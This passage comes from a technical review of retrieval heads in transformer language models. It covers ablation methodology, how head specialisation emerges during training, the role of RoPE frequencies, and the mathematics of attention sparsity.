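Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, regardless of how many were ablated. The ranking by attention to the needle uses the same contrast between needle and other text as LOCOS but leaves out what the heads write. It accounts for about half of the improvement over the copying scores, so on this model a better measure of reading helped about as much as measuring what the heads write. The benefit of measuring what heads write varied between models. On Qwen3-32B, LOCOS lowered the score to 0.077 and the attention-only ranking lowered it to 0.346. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only ranking lowered the score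 more, to 0.118 after 20 ablations, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

The ablation results could be circular, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's score, and removing them would lower that score whether or not they retrieve anything. To check this, Gema and colleagues ablated heads that contributed strongly to the answer but mainly from text outside the needle, and performance hardly changed. The model could also still do simple arithmetic and recall memorised facts without the top LOCOS heads, so removing them did not break it in general.

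Removing the same 50 heads also lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on other long-context tasks. It fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a story. But in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, removing the copying heads lowered MuSiQue accuracy more than removing the LOCOS heads did. Which ranking is better therefore depends on the model and the task. The NoLiMa texts in these tests had only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

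### A fixed pool with changing members active

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, object that average scores hide how much the set of active heads changes from one token to the next. They applied the copying test separately at every generated token, using random identifiers as needles. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were copying at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once. The Jaccard similarity between the sets at consecutive steps (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged only 0.28, which for two sets of 13 heads means about six in common.

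Lin and colleagues also compared the active heads with a fixed set of the heads that copied most often overall. The similarity was 0.35 for the top 20 heads and fell to 0.12 for the top 100. They conclude that the active heads are not simply a changing selection from a somewhat larger fixed set.

Their numbers support the opposite conclusion. If 13 heads are active and the fixed set has 100, the similarity cannot exceed 0.13, even if every active head belongs to the set. The reported value, 0.1236, is close to this ceiling. More generally, the average number of active heads inside the fixed set must be at least the average similarity multiplied by the size of the set. Dividing by the average number of active heads gives these lower bounds, assuming that both averages cover the same steps:

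| Model | Active heads per step | Share in fixed top 20 | Share in fixed top 50 | Share in fixed top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.97 | at least 54% | at least 81% | at least 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.69 | at least 65% | at least 91% | at least 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.18 | at least 46% | at least 75% | at least 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.20 | at least 67% | at least 90% | at least 99% |
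| Phi-4-mini | 6.13 | at least 60% | at least 89% | at least 99% |

A pool of 100 heads, or 6% to 15% of the heads in these models, therefore accounts for nearly all the copying. In Llama-3.1-8B, at least 138 heads outside the pool also copied at some point, but together they accounted for less than 5% of the activity. This fits Wu and colleagues' earlier finding that in Llama-2-7B-80K, 12 heads copied something in every test, while weaker heads responded only to certain tokens or contexts.

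The copying test probably exaggerates the changes between steps as well. If a head's weight on the right token drops from 0.31 to 0.29 while its weight on the sink stays at 0.30, the head no longer counts as active, although its output barely changes.

In their main causal experiment, Lin and colleagues identified the active heads at each step, masked them and generated the token again. This damaged retrieval far more than masking an equal number of heads from the fixed ranking. But the same result would also be expected if all the retrieving heads belonged to a fixed pool, because the researchers choose the step-by-step mask after seeing which heads are reading the needle, whereas a fixed mask of 13 heads leaves most of a 100-head pool untouched. Masking the whole pool would be a better test of whether heads outside it can retrieve the needle.

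A fixed set of heads also did fairly well when Lin and colleagues used five heads to select relevant parts of a text for question answering. On Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the heads afresh each time gave an F1 score of 0.559, against 0.510 for a fixed five. On Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads were better, 0.539 to 0.499, and on the other three models the difference was under 0.02. The active heads do change, but software could still list in advance the heads that are likely to need distant text. The list would have to include several times as many heads as are active at any one step.

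### Other tasks and other models

A list like this is most useful if the same heads retrieve different kinds of information. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested this with eight tasks that involve extracting facts from companies' annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For each task, they ranked the query-focused heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then ablated the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight.

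Within each model, heads selected for one task were generally important for the others too. But the damage from ablating a task's heads in one model was a poor predictor of the damage from ablating the same task's heads in another, explaining only 2% to 15% of the variation after adjusting for the number of heads ablated. How vulnerable each task was to ablation was more consistent across models, with 18% to 59% of the variation shared. Some facts may be harder to extract when retrieval is impaired, whichever heads perform it.

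All eight tasks involve extracting facts from similar documents, which makes transfer between them easier. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) compared a wider range of tasks. Retrieval scores for question answering were much less similar to those for finding which document to cite in a summary, and least similar to those for finding the statement that supports it. This suggests that some retrieval heads are task-specific, so a ranking based on needles or questions could omit heads that a model needs for other tasks.

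Models also differ in how strongly they concentrate retrieval in a few heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) trained a model to prefer its normal responses over those it generated with its retrieval heads masked. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a set of long-context tasks at 128,000 tokens from 46.40 to 48.68. Masking the same number of random non-retrieval heads instead raised it to 47.19, so about a third of the gain did not depend on choosing retrieval heads.

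In Qwen3-8B, where retrieval scores are spread over more heads, the average rose only from 44.73 to 45.62, and masking random heads gave a slightly better result, 45.86. Across four models, Ma and Okazaki found larger gains where retrieval was more concentrated. Four models is a small sample for a correlation, but we would expect this result if masking a small set of heads removes less of the retrieval ability in some models than in others.

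### What a drop in performance can establish

An ablation can fail because the code disables the wrong thing. An attention layer's output matrix mixes together the outputs of its heads. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found an existing implementation that set part of the layer's output to zero after this mixing, which removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the resulting importance scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

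Accuracy can also hide the effect of removing heads. GPT-2 small got 0% of the arithmetic questions right before any ablation, so its score could not fall. On a word-copying task it was right 99.5% of the time, and removing a head could make it much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct word, which can change in both cases. Similarly, if a model is almost perfect at simple arithmetic, unchanged accuracy after an ablation doesn't establish that the removed heads are specific to retrieval, because the model may still have become less confident in its arithmetic answers.

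Huang removed one head at a time, chose the five with the largest effects on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these five reduced the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average reduction was 0.029 for a random head and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. The selected heads were therefore unusually important, but it was less clear that they were important for copying in particular. They affected copying more than arithmetic, but random groups of five heads showed at least as large an average difference in about 8% of draws, and in 27% when Huang repeated the experiment with more examples. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, there was strong evidence that the selected heads were particularly important for copying.

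Controls from the same layers are important because retrieval heads tend to cluster at certain depths. Gema and colleagues' LOCOS heads were mostly in the later layers of the Qwen3 models, while their random heads came from the whole model. Part of the difference between the two groups could therefore come from which layers the heads were in. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, uses a stricter comparison. It measures how far the score after removing the retrieval heads falls below the average score after removing equally many other heads in each layer.

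Even a well-controlled ablation can underestimate a head's role if other heads compensate for its loss. If two heads both supply the answer and either one is enough, the answer is lost only when both are removed. Lin and colleagues observed something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. When they masked at least five active heads, an average of between 4.5 and 7 of the fixed top 20 became newly active at the peak. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20, but this compensation means that a head can take part in retrieval even if removing it alone has no visible effect.

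*HydraHead* uses a procedure that blocks most of this compensation. It starts with two prompts that differ only in the number hidden in the text, so each prompt has a different correct answer. The model processes the original prompt, but one head's output comes from the run on the altered prompt. The outputs of later attention layers stay fixed, so later heads can't react. Let m be the amount by which the model prefers the original number to the altered one. The importance of the head is

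(m_original − m_replaced) / (m_original − m_altered)

If m is 8 for the original prompt, −8 for the altered one and 6 after replacing the head's output, the head's importance is (8 − 6)/(8 − (−8)), or 0.125. Because both prompts are ordinary text, the replacement output is one the model could normally produce. Setting an output to zero can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, which may cause some of the damage.

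Holding the later layers fixed can miss a head that works by passing information to another head. *HydraHead* therefore traces these connections backwards, replacing only what earlier heads send to the important ones. For long-context retrieval, two rounds of tracing found almost all the contributing heads.

Before these interventions, *HydraHead* measured how much each head contributes directly to the score of the correct answer in a long-context retrieval task. Within a layer, a few heads contributed substantially and many contributed almost nothing. The important heads were mainly in the deeper layers. Whole layers differed less sharply because neighbouring layers had similar outputs, so the study chose individual heads, not layers, to keep full attention. The final ranking of Qwen3-1.7B's heads was stable after about six examples, but all the retrieval examples were needle tasks of 4,000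 tokens, so the same heads may not be important in a contract or a long program.

An ablation can identify heads whose outputs an approximation must preserve, but none of these methods measures how many tokens those heads need. Setting their token budgets requires separate measurements.

### Heads with several jobs

Describing a head by the task used to find it can be misleading. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interactive tool for inspecting heads and uses it to examine heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad range of text. Earlier work had found that one head helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. The tool revealed two unrelated behaviours in the same head. It connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which is split into "1" and "776", and the parts of long words such as "interpretability".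 Ablating the head and testing the model only on line breaks would miss both behaviours.

Another head appears to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. It had seemed to have the narrower function of selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly were such questions. Luger and colleagues think the broader function is probably a single behaviour, but they don't have a precise enough description to test it fully.

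In a third case, a head reading "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" gave 87% of its attention to an unimportant "a", because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position. The later head responds when two places don't match, and its attention to the "a" fell to 8% when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia". Removing the earlier head could therefore change what the later one reads, and an ablation would measure the combined effect as if it came from the earlier head alone. Luger and colleagues note that heads which often attend over long distances have been studied less, so it is unclear how common such chains are among retrieval heads.

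### Evidence that heads are not the right unit

If a model's functions were spread evenly across its heads, there would be little reason to choose a separate approximation for each head. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) found signs of such an even spread in ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images. Their method, CODEC, estimates how much each internal dimension contributes to the output. They added up the contributions within each of a layer's 12 heads, measured how unevenly the heads shared the total, and then repeated the calculation with 12 random groups of dimensions.

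The real heads were only slightly more uneven than the random groups, and the difference was smaller than the normal variation between images. Individual dimensions differed considerably in how much they contributed. Melander and colleagues conclude that the heads are minimally specialised and that the important dimensions are spread across them.

However, heads can contribute equally while doing different things. If 12 heads each read a different part of an image and contribute equally to the result, this measure gives its lowest possible value. It also doesn't show whether some heads read a few image patches while others read them all. And classifying an image is quite different from finding one sentence in a long document, where most of the input is irrelevant and a few heads can supply the whole answer. The result is good evidence that not every transformer relies mainly on a few heads,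 but it doesn't contradict the retrieval experiments.

The comparison with random groups of dimensions would still be useful in language models, because ablating random heads only tests whether the selected heads matter more than other heads. It can't show whether a head is a better unit than an arbitrary group of the same number of dimensions. There is some reason to expect that it is, because all the dimensions of a head's output use the same attention weights, so an error in selecting tokens affects all of them.

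## How training and position encoding make heads differ

The heads in a layer begin training with matrices of the same shape, filled with random numbers. Training turns the small differences between these numbers into the differences between the finished heads. No head is designed specifically for distant facts or for recent text.

### Heads that change suddenly

The best-known example is the induction head. Suppose a text has mentioned "Clara Venn" and later reaches "Clara" again. An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Clara" and makes the model more likely to write "Venn". According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that such heads appear within a short stretch of training, at the same time as a bump in the loss curve and a sudden improvement in the model's use of context. One plausible reason they appear so suddenly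 is that the task usually takes two heads in succession. The first records, at each position, which token came before, and the second uses that record to find the token that followed the earlier "Clara". Neither head is much use alone, so training does little to strengthen one until the other exists.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed one head through the training of a model with 160 million parameters. The share of the head's attention on its eventual target was 0.047 at step 512, 0.009 at step 2,000 and 0.849 at step 3,000. In a model with 410 million parameters, the share for a similar head jumped from 0.062 to 0.722 and later fell back to 0.336. The researchers chose these heads for their behaviour at the end of training, which guarantees that the share rises at some point but not that it rises within a thousand steps.

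How suddenly heads learn to find earlier occurrences of the current token depends on what training rewards. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) compared ordinary training with HAPAX, a variant that reduces the reward for copying text word for word. Under HAPAX, heads still learned to find these occurrences, but gradually, over 1,800 steps. Because the experiment changed the training objective, it is better evidence of a cause than two measurements changing at the same time during training.

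### Retrieval heads in OLMo-2

The developers of OLMo-2, a family of open models, also released checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, counted retrieval heads in 45 checkpoints of the 7B model, covering 84 billion to 3,859 billion training tokens. The test hides a random five-character passphrase in text from a book. A head counts as a retrieval head if, at the answer position, its largest attention weight falls on the passphrase often enough to give an average score above 0.1.

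About 100 of the model's 1,024 heads qualified as retrieval heads at each checkpoint up to about 2,014 billion tokens, roughly halfway through training. The earliest checkpoint was at 84 billion tokens. After the halfway point, the number rose sharply and settled between 300 and 449.

The apparent gain of hundreds of retrieval heads at that point probably reflects a count that is very sensitive to small changes. At step 700,000 the count dropped to 112, between neighbouring values of 300 to 400, and it seems unlikely that the model lost most of its retrieval heads and promptly relearned them. Whether a head is counted depends only on its largest weight, so a slight weakening of the attention sink across the model could push many heads over the threshold together.

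Bayram found 87 retrieval heads in the finished model, fewer than in the supposedly early phase. Either later training reversed the rise, or the two measurements used different settings, such as the threshold or context length, which affect the count. All the checkpoints come from one training run, so another run might not show the jump.

Simple copying starts much earlier. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on prompts in which some labels occurred twice. Both models were already biased toward repeating such a label at their first checkpoints, after 21 billion tokens for the smaller model and 42 billion for the larger. Disabling 16 heads that attend to duplicate tokens removed the bias. The ability to find a label by its class appeared last. How early retrieval emerges therefore depends heavily on what the model has to match.

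Bayram also tested whether the finished 7B model depends on its retrieval heads. Setting the outputs of all 87 to zero reduced passphrase accuracy from 100% to 0%, while doing the same to 87 random other heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling 58 retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 58%, and disabling 58 random heads again had no effect. Bayram didn't match the random heads to the retrieval heads by layer, so depth could account for part of the difference. Because the ablation used finished models, the results don't show whether the heads that crossed the threshold late added anything to the hundred already there.

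### Later training keeps the same heads

Developers often train a finished model further, for example on longer texts. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) compared the 30 heads with the highest retrieval scores at successive checkpoints of such training. Over the first 20 billion tokens, 24 of the 30 heads stayed in this group. After that, neighbouring checkpoints always shared at least 28 of the 30. Retrieval scores rose mostly in heads that already retrieved.

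*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) found the same pattern in models with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens and then on 8 billion more. In the models with 128-dimensional heads, the average number of retrieval heads rose from 4 to 7, and all the earlier ones remained. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), the number of retrieval heads rose from 10 to 13 or 14 early in long-context training and then levelled off, although the model's performance kept improving.

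These results fit the earlier finding by Wu and colleagues that Llama-2-7B already had the retrieval heads that its 80,000-token version uses. They suggest that a list of retrieval heads made after ordinary pretraining would need only small additions later, but they don't explain how those particular heads came to retrieve.

### A model simple enough to solve

Two papers from the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) approach that question with mathematics. In the first, *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) study a task with a single relevant location. Each sequence has a handful of tokens, and each token is a vector of D random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal, and the layer has to output that token. The signal is a weighted sum of a few fixed directions, with weights that can change between sequences.

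Each head in the attention layer has one learned vector, scores every token by its dot product with that vector, and applies softmax to the scores. The layer averages the heads' outputs and has no position encoding or output matrix.

In one version, the signal has one part that always points the same way and another that is equally likely to have a plus or a minus sign. During training, all the heads first move together towards the constant direction. Much later they separate, some favouring plus and others minus. In a simulation with D = 10,000, the heads began moving together after about 1 unit of training time and separated after about 10.

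A small calculation shows why it helps for two heads to favour opposite signs. It ignores the constant direction and the noise, and assumes that the relevant token scores 3 in a head that favours its sign and −3 in a head that favours the opposite sign, while four other tokens score 0. If both heads favour plus, they give the relevant token 83% of their weight in half of the sequences and 1% in the other half. If each favours a different sign, their average is 42% in every sequence. The mean weight is the same, but training minimises squared error, which penalises the near-total misses heavily. If we count only the shortfall on the relevant token, the average squared error is 0.50 for the matching heads and 0.33 for the split pair.

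The split is slow because it starts from small random differences between the heads. Without these differences, the heads would receive identical gradients and stay identical. At the start of the simulation, a head's alignment with the varying direction is typically around 0.01. If it doubled every unit of time, it would take almost seven units to reach 1. The starting alignment shrinks as D grows, so the delay grows with the logarithm of D.

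If the signal varies in several directions, the heads learn them one after another, from strongest to weakest. Sagitova and colleagues also found that poorly aligned heads add noise to the output, because softmax forces their attention weights to sum to one. Softmax variants that let a head switch off reduced the error. gpt-oss uses a similar mechanism, a learned term in the softmax denominator.

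### Specialisation as a threshold in the amount of data

A model usually sees more data as it trains, so a sudden change could come from the extra training or the extra data. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) separated the two by calculating the best possible fit to a fixed number of sequences, N, with a penalty on large weights. They used the same task and let N and D grow together with the ratio α = N/D fixed.

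With two heads and a strong enough penalty, the best solution has two identical heads when α is below a critical value, and the layer does not use the varying direction. Above that value, the heads take opposite signs. Their alignment with the varying direction rises smoothly from zero at the critical value, but the error curve has a kink there. In this sense, specialisation is a phase transition. If several directions vary in strength, each has its own threshold, and weaker ones need more data.

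The two papers connect in a limiting case with a strong penalty and tiny initial weights, where the curvature C of the loss along the direction that the heads are about to learn sets both thresholds. After rescaling, the required data and the required training time both equal 1/C, so a direction with twice the curvature needs half as much of each. The calculation relies on the replica method from statistical physics, including a symmetry assumption that nobody has proved for this problem. Simulations with D in the thousands closely matched its predictions.

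With a weak penalty, there is also a range of α in which neither head has learned the varying direction, and the heads differ only because they fit chance patterns in the training data. Two heads with visibly different attention maps may therefore not serve different useful functions.

Catteau and colleagues then looked for a similar threshold in BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. Some BERT heads follow grammar, for instance by linking an object to its verb. They trained small BERT models from scratch on fixed datasets of different sizes, with five runs per size, and measured how often the best head found a word's grammatical parent. The score rose steeply over a particular range of dataset sizes, where the validation error also changed abruptly.

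An exact kink exists only in the limit of infinite size, so a real experiment can't demonstrate one. This experiment also didn't fully separate the effect of the amount of data from that of training time, because the researchers evaluated each model at its lowest validation error. A model with little data normally reaches that point early, before it starts to overfit. They suggest training the models to convergence with a penalty as a cleaner test.

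These models explain how heads that start almost alike can come to attend to different things. They don't explain why one head in Qwen3-Coder needs a few dozen tokens and another needs tens of thousands, because the solvable task always has just one token to find.

### Real text and random bytes

If the content of the training text shapes heads, text without structure should produce different heads. Yang and Li tested this with two tiny models that read text byte by byte, one with 3.2 million parameters in the GPT-NeoX design and one with 4.3 million in the Qwen3 design. They trained each model three times on real text and three times on random bytes, and classified a head as sparse if at most 10% of the tokens were enough to cover 90% of its attention mass.

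On real text, about 93% of the heads in the first model and 75% in the second became sparse. Some heads also became sparse on random bytes, but the proportions were lower. Only the data differed within each design, so this is causal evidence that structure in the text makes heads concentrate. The gap between 93% and 75% must come from something else, such as the model's design or size.

A second control gave a less clear result. As a small Qwen3-style model learned from real books, the median share of tokens needed for 90% coverage fell from 67% to 30%, and next-token accuracy rose to 41%. With shuffled text, the share also fell, even though accuracy stayed near its chance level of 5%. Attention sinks may explain this, but a peaked attention map isn't enough to show that a head has learned something useful.

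### How RoPE splits a score into frequencies

The heads in the solvable models diverge without any position encoding. In most language models, though, RoPE also affects which tokens a head can single out. It divides the query and the key into pairs of coordinates and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. A head with 128 dimensions has 64 pairs, numbered r = 0 to 63. At position t, RoPE rotates pair r by an angle of tω_r, where

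ω_r = b^(−2r/128)

and b is a constant called the base, originally 10,000. Rotating two arrows by the same angle doesn't change their dot product, so only the distance between the tokens matters. Let Δ be that distance, and let φ_r be the angle between the query's arrow and the key's arrow before rotation. The dot product is then

q·k = Σ_r |q_r| |k_r| cos(φ_r + Δω_r)

Each pair adds a wave to the score. The content of the two tokens determines the wave's height and starting point, but its speed, ω_r, is fixed. One full cycle takes 2π/ω_r tokens. For the fastest pair, ω_r is 1 and a cycle takes about 6.3 tokens. For the slowest, ω_r is 10,000^(−63/64), or about 0.000115, and a cycle takes about 54,400 tokens.

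The table shows how much each of five pairs contributes at three distances, for the case where the query's and key's arrows have length 1 and point the same way before rotation. Each pair would then contribute 1 at distance zero.

| Pair | Tokens per turn | 3 tokens back | 1,000 tokens back | 1,003 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | −0.99 | 0.56 | −0.67 |
| 16 | 63 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
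| 32 | 628 | 1.00 | −0.84 | −0.82 |
| 48 | 6,283 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Slow pairs are better suited to helping a head find a fact that could be anywhere in the last few thousand tokens. The fastest pair raises the fact's score if it is 1,000 tokens back but lowers it if it is 1,003 tokens back. Over many distances these effects cancel, so the pair can't help consistently. The slowest pair contributes almost the same amount at every distance in that range, so its contribution depends almost entirely on content.

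A head that attends to the previous token, by contrast, has to score one token back higher than two tokens back, whatever those tokens are. If the fastest pair's wave peaks at a distance of 1, its contribution falls by 46% at a distance of 2. The slowest pair's contribution would fall by less than a hundred-millionth, too little to tell neighbours apart. But the fastest pair's wave peaks again about every six tokens, so the head has to combine it with slower pairs to single out one position.

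Raising the base slows most of the pairs. With a base of 500,000, the slowest pair takes about 2.6 million tokens to turn once, so it barely rotates in any ordinary context.

### Removing frequencies from finished models

Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, trained a single attention head on a toy task, retrieving the value for a query from a random set of key-value pairs. With RoPE, the head learned small weights for the fastest-rotating dimensions, and removing those dimensions hardly affected the loss. This pattern did not appear without RoPE, so in this setting the encoding caused the head to make little use of some of its dimensions.

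They then tested three released models on answering questions from 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. In the heads that attended strongly from the question and answer to the documents, they masked either the fastest or the slowest of the 128 dimensions. The table shows accuracy averaged over three positions of the document containing the answer.

| Model | Nothing masked | 32 fastest masked | 16 slowest masked | 32 slowest masked |
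|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 53.4 | 27.7 | 15.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.7 | 56.9 | 46.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 | 56.5 | 19.9 | 0.6 |

A quarter of the dimensions in these heads contributed almost nothing to the answers, while another quarter was essential. In two of the models, the effect of masking dimensions also depended on how far the answer was from the question. With the 16 slowest-rotating dimensions masked, Llama's accuracy fell from 60.5 to 13.8 when the answer was in the first document, but rose slightly when it was in the last, just before the question. OLMo-2 also lost much more accuracy on the first document than on the last. Qwen did badly under the same masking wherever the answer was, so its slow dimensions must do more than match distant text.

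Bayram repeated the test with stricter controls, using passphrases hidden in 4,096 tokens of text. In OLMo-2-7B, zeroing the 32 slowest dimensions in the 30 strongest retrieval heads cut accuracy from 100% to 17.5%, while zeroing 32 random dimensions in the same heads left it at 98%. Zeroing only the 16 slowest dimensions cut accuracy to 88.5% and raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text by only 0.9%. Doing the same in other heads from the same layers had no effect on accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions in the retrieval heads cut accuracy to 31% and raised perplexity by 10%.

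OLMo-2 has a base of 500,000, so even the fastest of those 16 dimensions needs about 600,000 tokens for a full turn and rotates less than three degrees over a 4,096-token text. In practice these dimensions hardly encode position, so the retrieval heads lost a few coordinates for comparing content. This may help explain why Zhou and colleagues could estimate a retrieval head's weights with a selector that compares only 16 numbers per token.

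In Mistral-7B, zeroing slow dimensions in 31% of the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, whereas zeroing them in all the retrieval heads lowered it by 69 points. The remaining heads can evidently compensate for a partial loss, so a small drop in accuracy may not mean that the zeroed dimensions are unimportant.

Removing a pair of dimensions removes both its content and its rotation. To separate the two effects, Shi, Yin and Li (2026), in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, first removed one pair's contribution to a head's scores and measured how much the attention weights changed. Then they kept the pair's content but stopped its rotation, and measured the change again. In Qwen3-4B, heads with a strong retrieval tendency relied mainly on slow pairs, and stopping the rotation of those pairs made little difference. Heads that relied on a band of medium-slow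 pairs, or on faster ones, attended differently without the rotation, so they were using position.

Many heads did both retrieval and position-tracking, so these are better understood as functions that a head can combine than as two kinds of head. All these interventions show what a trained model depends on, but not whether a different position encoding would have produced different heads.

### Comparing models with different bases

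One way to approach that question is to compare models that already exist. Bayram tested the idea that a high base prevents retrieval heads from forming, using the same passphrase tests in four models:

| Model | RoPE base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

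The numbers don't fit that idea, but they don't show that a high base helps either, because no two of the models differ only in their base. Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 have the same base, yet one has almost twice as many retrieval heads as the other. That gap is far larger than the one between the two Llama models, whose bases differ fiftyfold. Differences in training data, architecture and tokenizer could easily hide any effect of the base.

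### Changing the rotations during training

Training models that differ only in their rotations gives much better evidence. Shi and colleagues trained two models with 380 million parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens, one with a base of 10,000 and the other with a base of 1,000,000. In both, heads relied heavily on a band of two neighbouring pairs to track position. The band was pairs 21 and 22 in the first model and pairs 14 and 15 in the second, but the periods were similar, at about 2,650 to 3,500 tokens in the first and 2,650 to 4,100 in the second. In a third model, with a base of 10,000 but trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, the band's period rose to about 6,300 tokens. So the length of the training texts, not the base, set the longest distances over which heads tracked position.

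This causes problems on longer texts. The researchers trained two more models in which the slower pairs didn't rotate, and in one of them the critical band didn't rotate either. On a needle test at 4,096 tokens, twice the training length, that model scored 83.2%, while the model with the rotating band scored 11.8% and ordinary RoPE scored 11.0%. All three models were about equally accurate on short common-sense questions. However, the model without the rotating band still failed at some longer lengths, including 3,000 tokens.

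Shi and colleagues also built different roles for heads into the architecture, giving some heads full attention without position encoding and the others linear attention, which replaces the KV cache with a fixed-size running summary. On a needle test, average accuracy over many lengths was 13.8% for a standard transformer and 42.4% for a model with only linear attention. Alternating whole layers of the two types gave 49.5%, and mixing them within every layer gave 49.4%. Removing the full-attention heads from the first and last layers of the mixed model raised its accuracy to 60.1%.

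Much of the improvement over the standard transformer thus came with linear attention alone. On this test, choosing which layers have retrieval heads worked better than alternating layers, but mixing head types within a layer did not.

Another option is to let each head learn its own rotation speeds, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose in *AdaRoPE*. They first trained a single small head to decide whether a certain token lay inside a window of positions far back in the text. With standard RoPE, the head used only a narrow range of frequencies, and this range shifted lower as the window widened. Fourier analysis leads us to expect this shift, since a wide window consists mainly of slow waves and a narrow one needs fast waves too. In one case, three of the head's four pairs were almost idle. When the head could adjust its frequencies, it used all four and was more accurate.

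AdaRoPE learns a separate set of frequencies for each key-value head and, for each query head, how much to sharpen attention as the context grows. In full-sized training runs across four designs with 430 million to 2.7 billion parameters, it gave the best average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The deeper layers, where Zhou and colleagues found most of the retrieval heads in Qwen3-Coder, tended to learn slower frequencies. The gains are causal evidence that fixed RoPE is a poor fit for at least some heads. Measuring how much of the gain comes from letting heads differ requires comparing AdaRoPE with learned frequencies that all heads share.

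*HiSA* (Borbely, Salzmann and Verscheure, 2026) goes further and computes only part of the query-key product, chosen by a fixed rule based on token positions. Models trained from scratch this way performed better than models with the complete product while computing only about a third of it. The researchers also report that ordinary attention learns to suppress the parts that HiSA omits. This differs from choosing tokens, because every token still gets a score.

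It is much less certain whether a head's frequencies also affect how many tokens it reads. Wang and colleagues profiled two heads in Llama-3-8B and measured their effective length, 1/Σaᵢ², which equals the number of tokens when the attention weights aᵢ are uniform and 1 when a single token has all the weight. The head in the first layer used the frequencies fairly evenly, and its effective length was in the hundreds and grew roughly in proportion to the context. The head in layer 29 used a few frequencies heavily, and its effective length stayed between about 1 and 2.

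That is a correlation in two heads chosen to illustrate a contrast. The second head may not be retrieving anything, because a head that puts 80% of its weight on the attention sink has an effective length of at most 1.6, however the remaining 20% is distributed.

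## The mathematics of how many tokens a head needs

Measurements show that heads differ enormously in how many tokens they need, and arithmetic explains much of the difference. For one head and one query, the attention output depends only on the tokens' scores and values.

Yang and Li separate four properties that people often call "sparse attention". A head may have few large weights. It may need few tokens to reach a target coverage, such as 90%. Its output may change little when the other tokens are dropped. And the model may do its task just as well afterwards. None of these properties guarantees the next.

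A few tokens can have very large weights and still hold little of the attention mass. If the scaled scores of 100,000 tokens follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, only about a dozen tokens have more than 24 times the average weight, and together they hold 0.4% of the mass. Covering 90% of the mass takes about 61,000 tokens.

Keeping the tokens that hold most of the attention mass can still give the wrong output. Suppose each value is a single number, and the kept tokens hold 90% of the mass and have an average value of 1, while the dropped tokens average −5. The exact output is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. The approximate output, which averages only the kept tokens, is 1, or 2.5 times the exact output.

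A small error in the attention output can change the model's answer. Suppose later layers choose between two answers by the sign of one coordinate, and that coordinate is 0.02 in an output vector of length 1. An error of 0.03 in that coordinate, with the opposite sign, flips the answer. A much larger error in a direction that no later layer uses would have no effect.

### How fast the scores fall

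Coverage depends on how quickly the scores fall from the highest-ranked token to the lowest. If G(j) is the gap between the top score and the j-th highest, the j-th token has e^(−G(j)) times the weight of the top one. Yang and Li's coverage theorem compares G(j) with ln j. Let n be the number of tokens and K the number needed to cover all but a share η of the total weight.

- If G(j) ≥ γ ln j − b at every rank, with γ > 1, then K is at most (e^b / ((γ−1)η))^(1/(γ−1)), rounded up. This limit doesn't depend on n.
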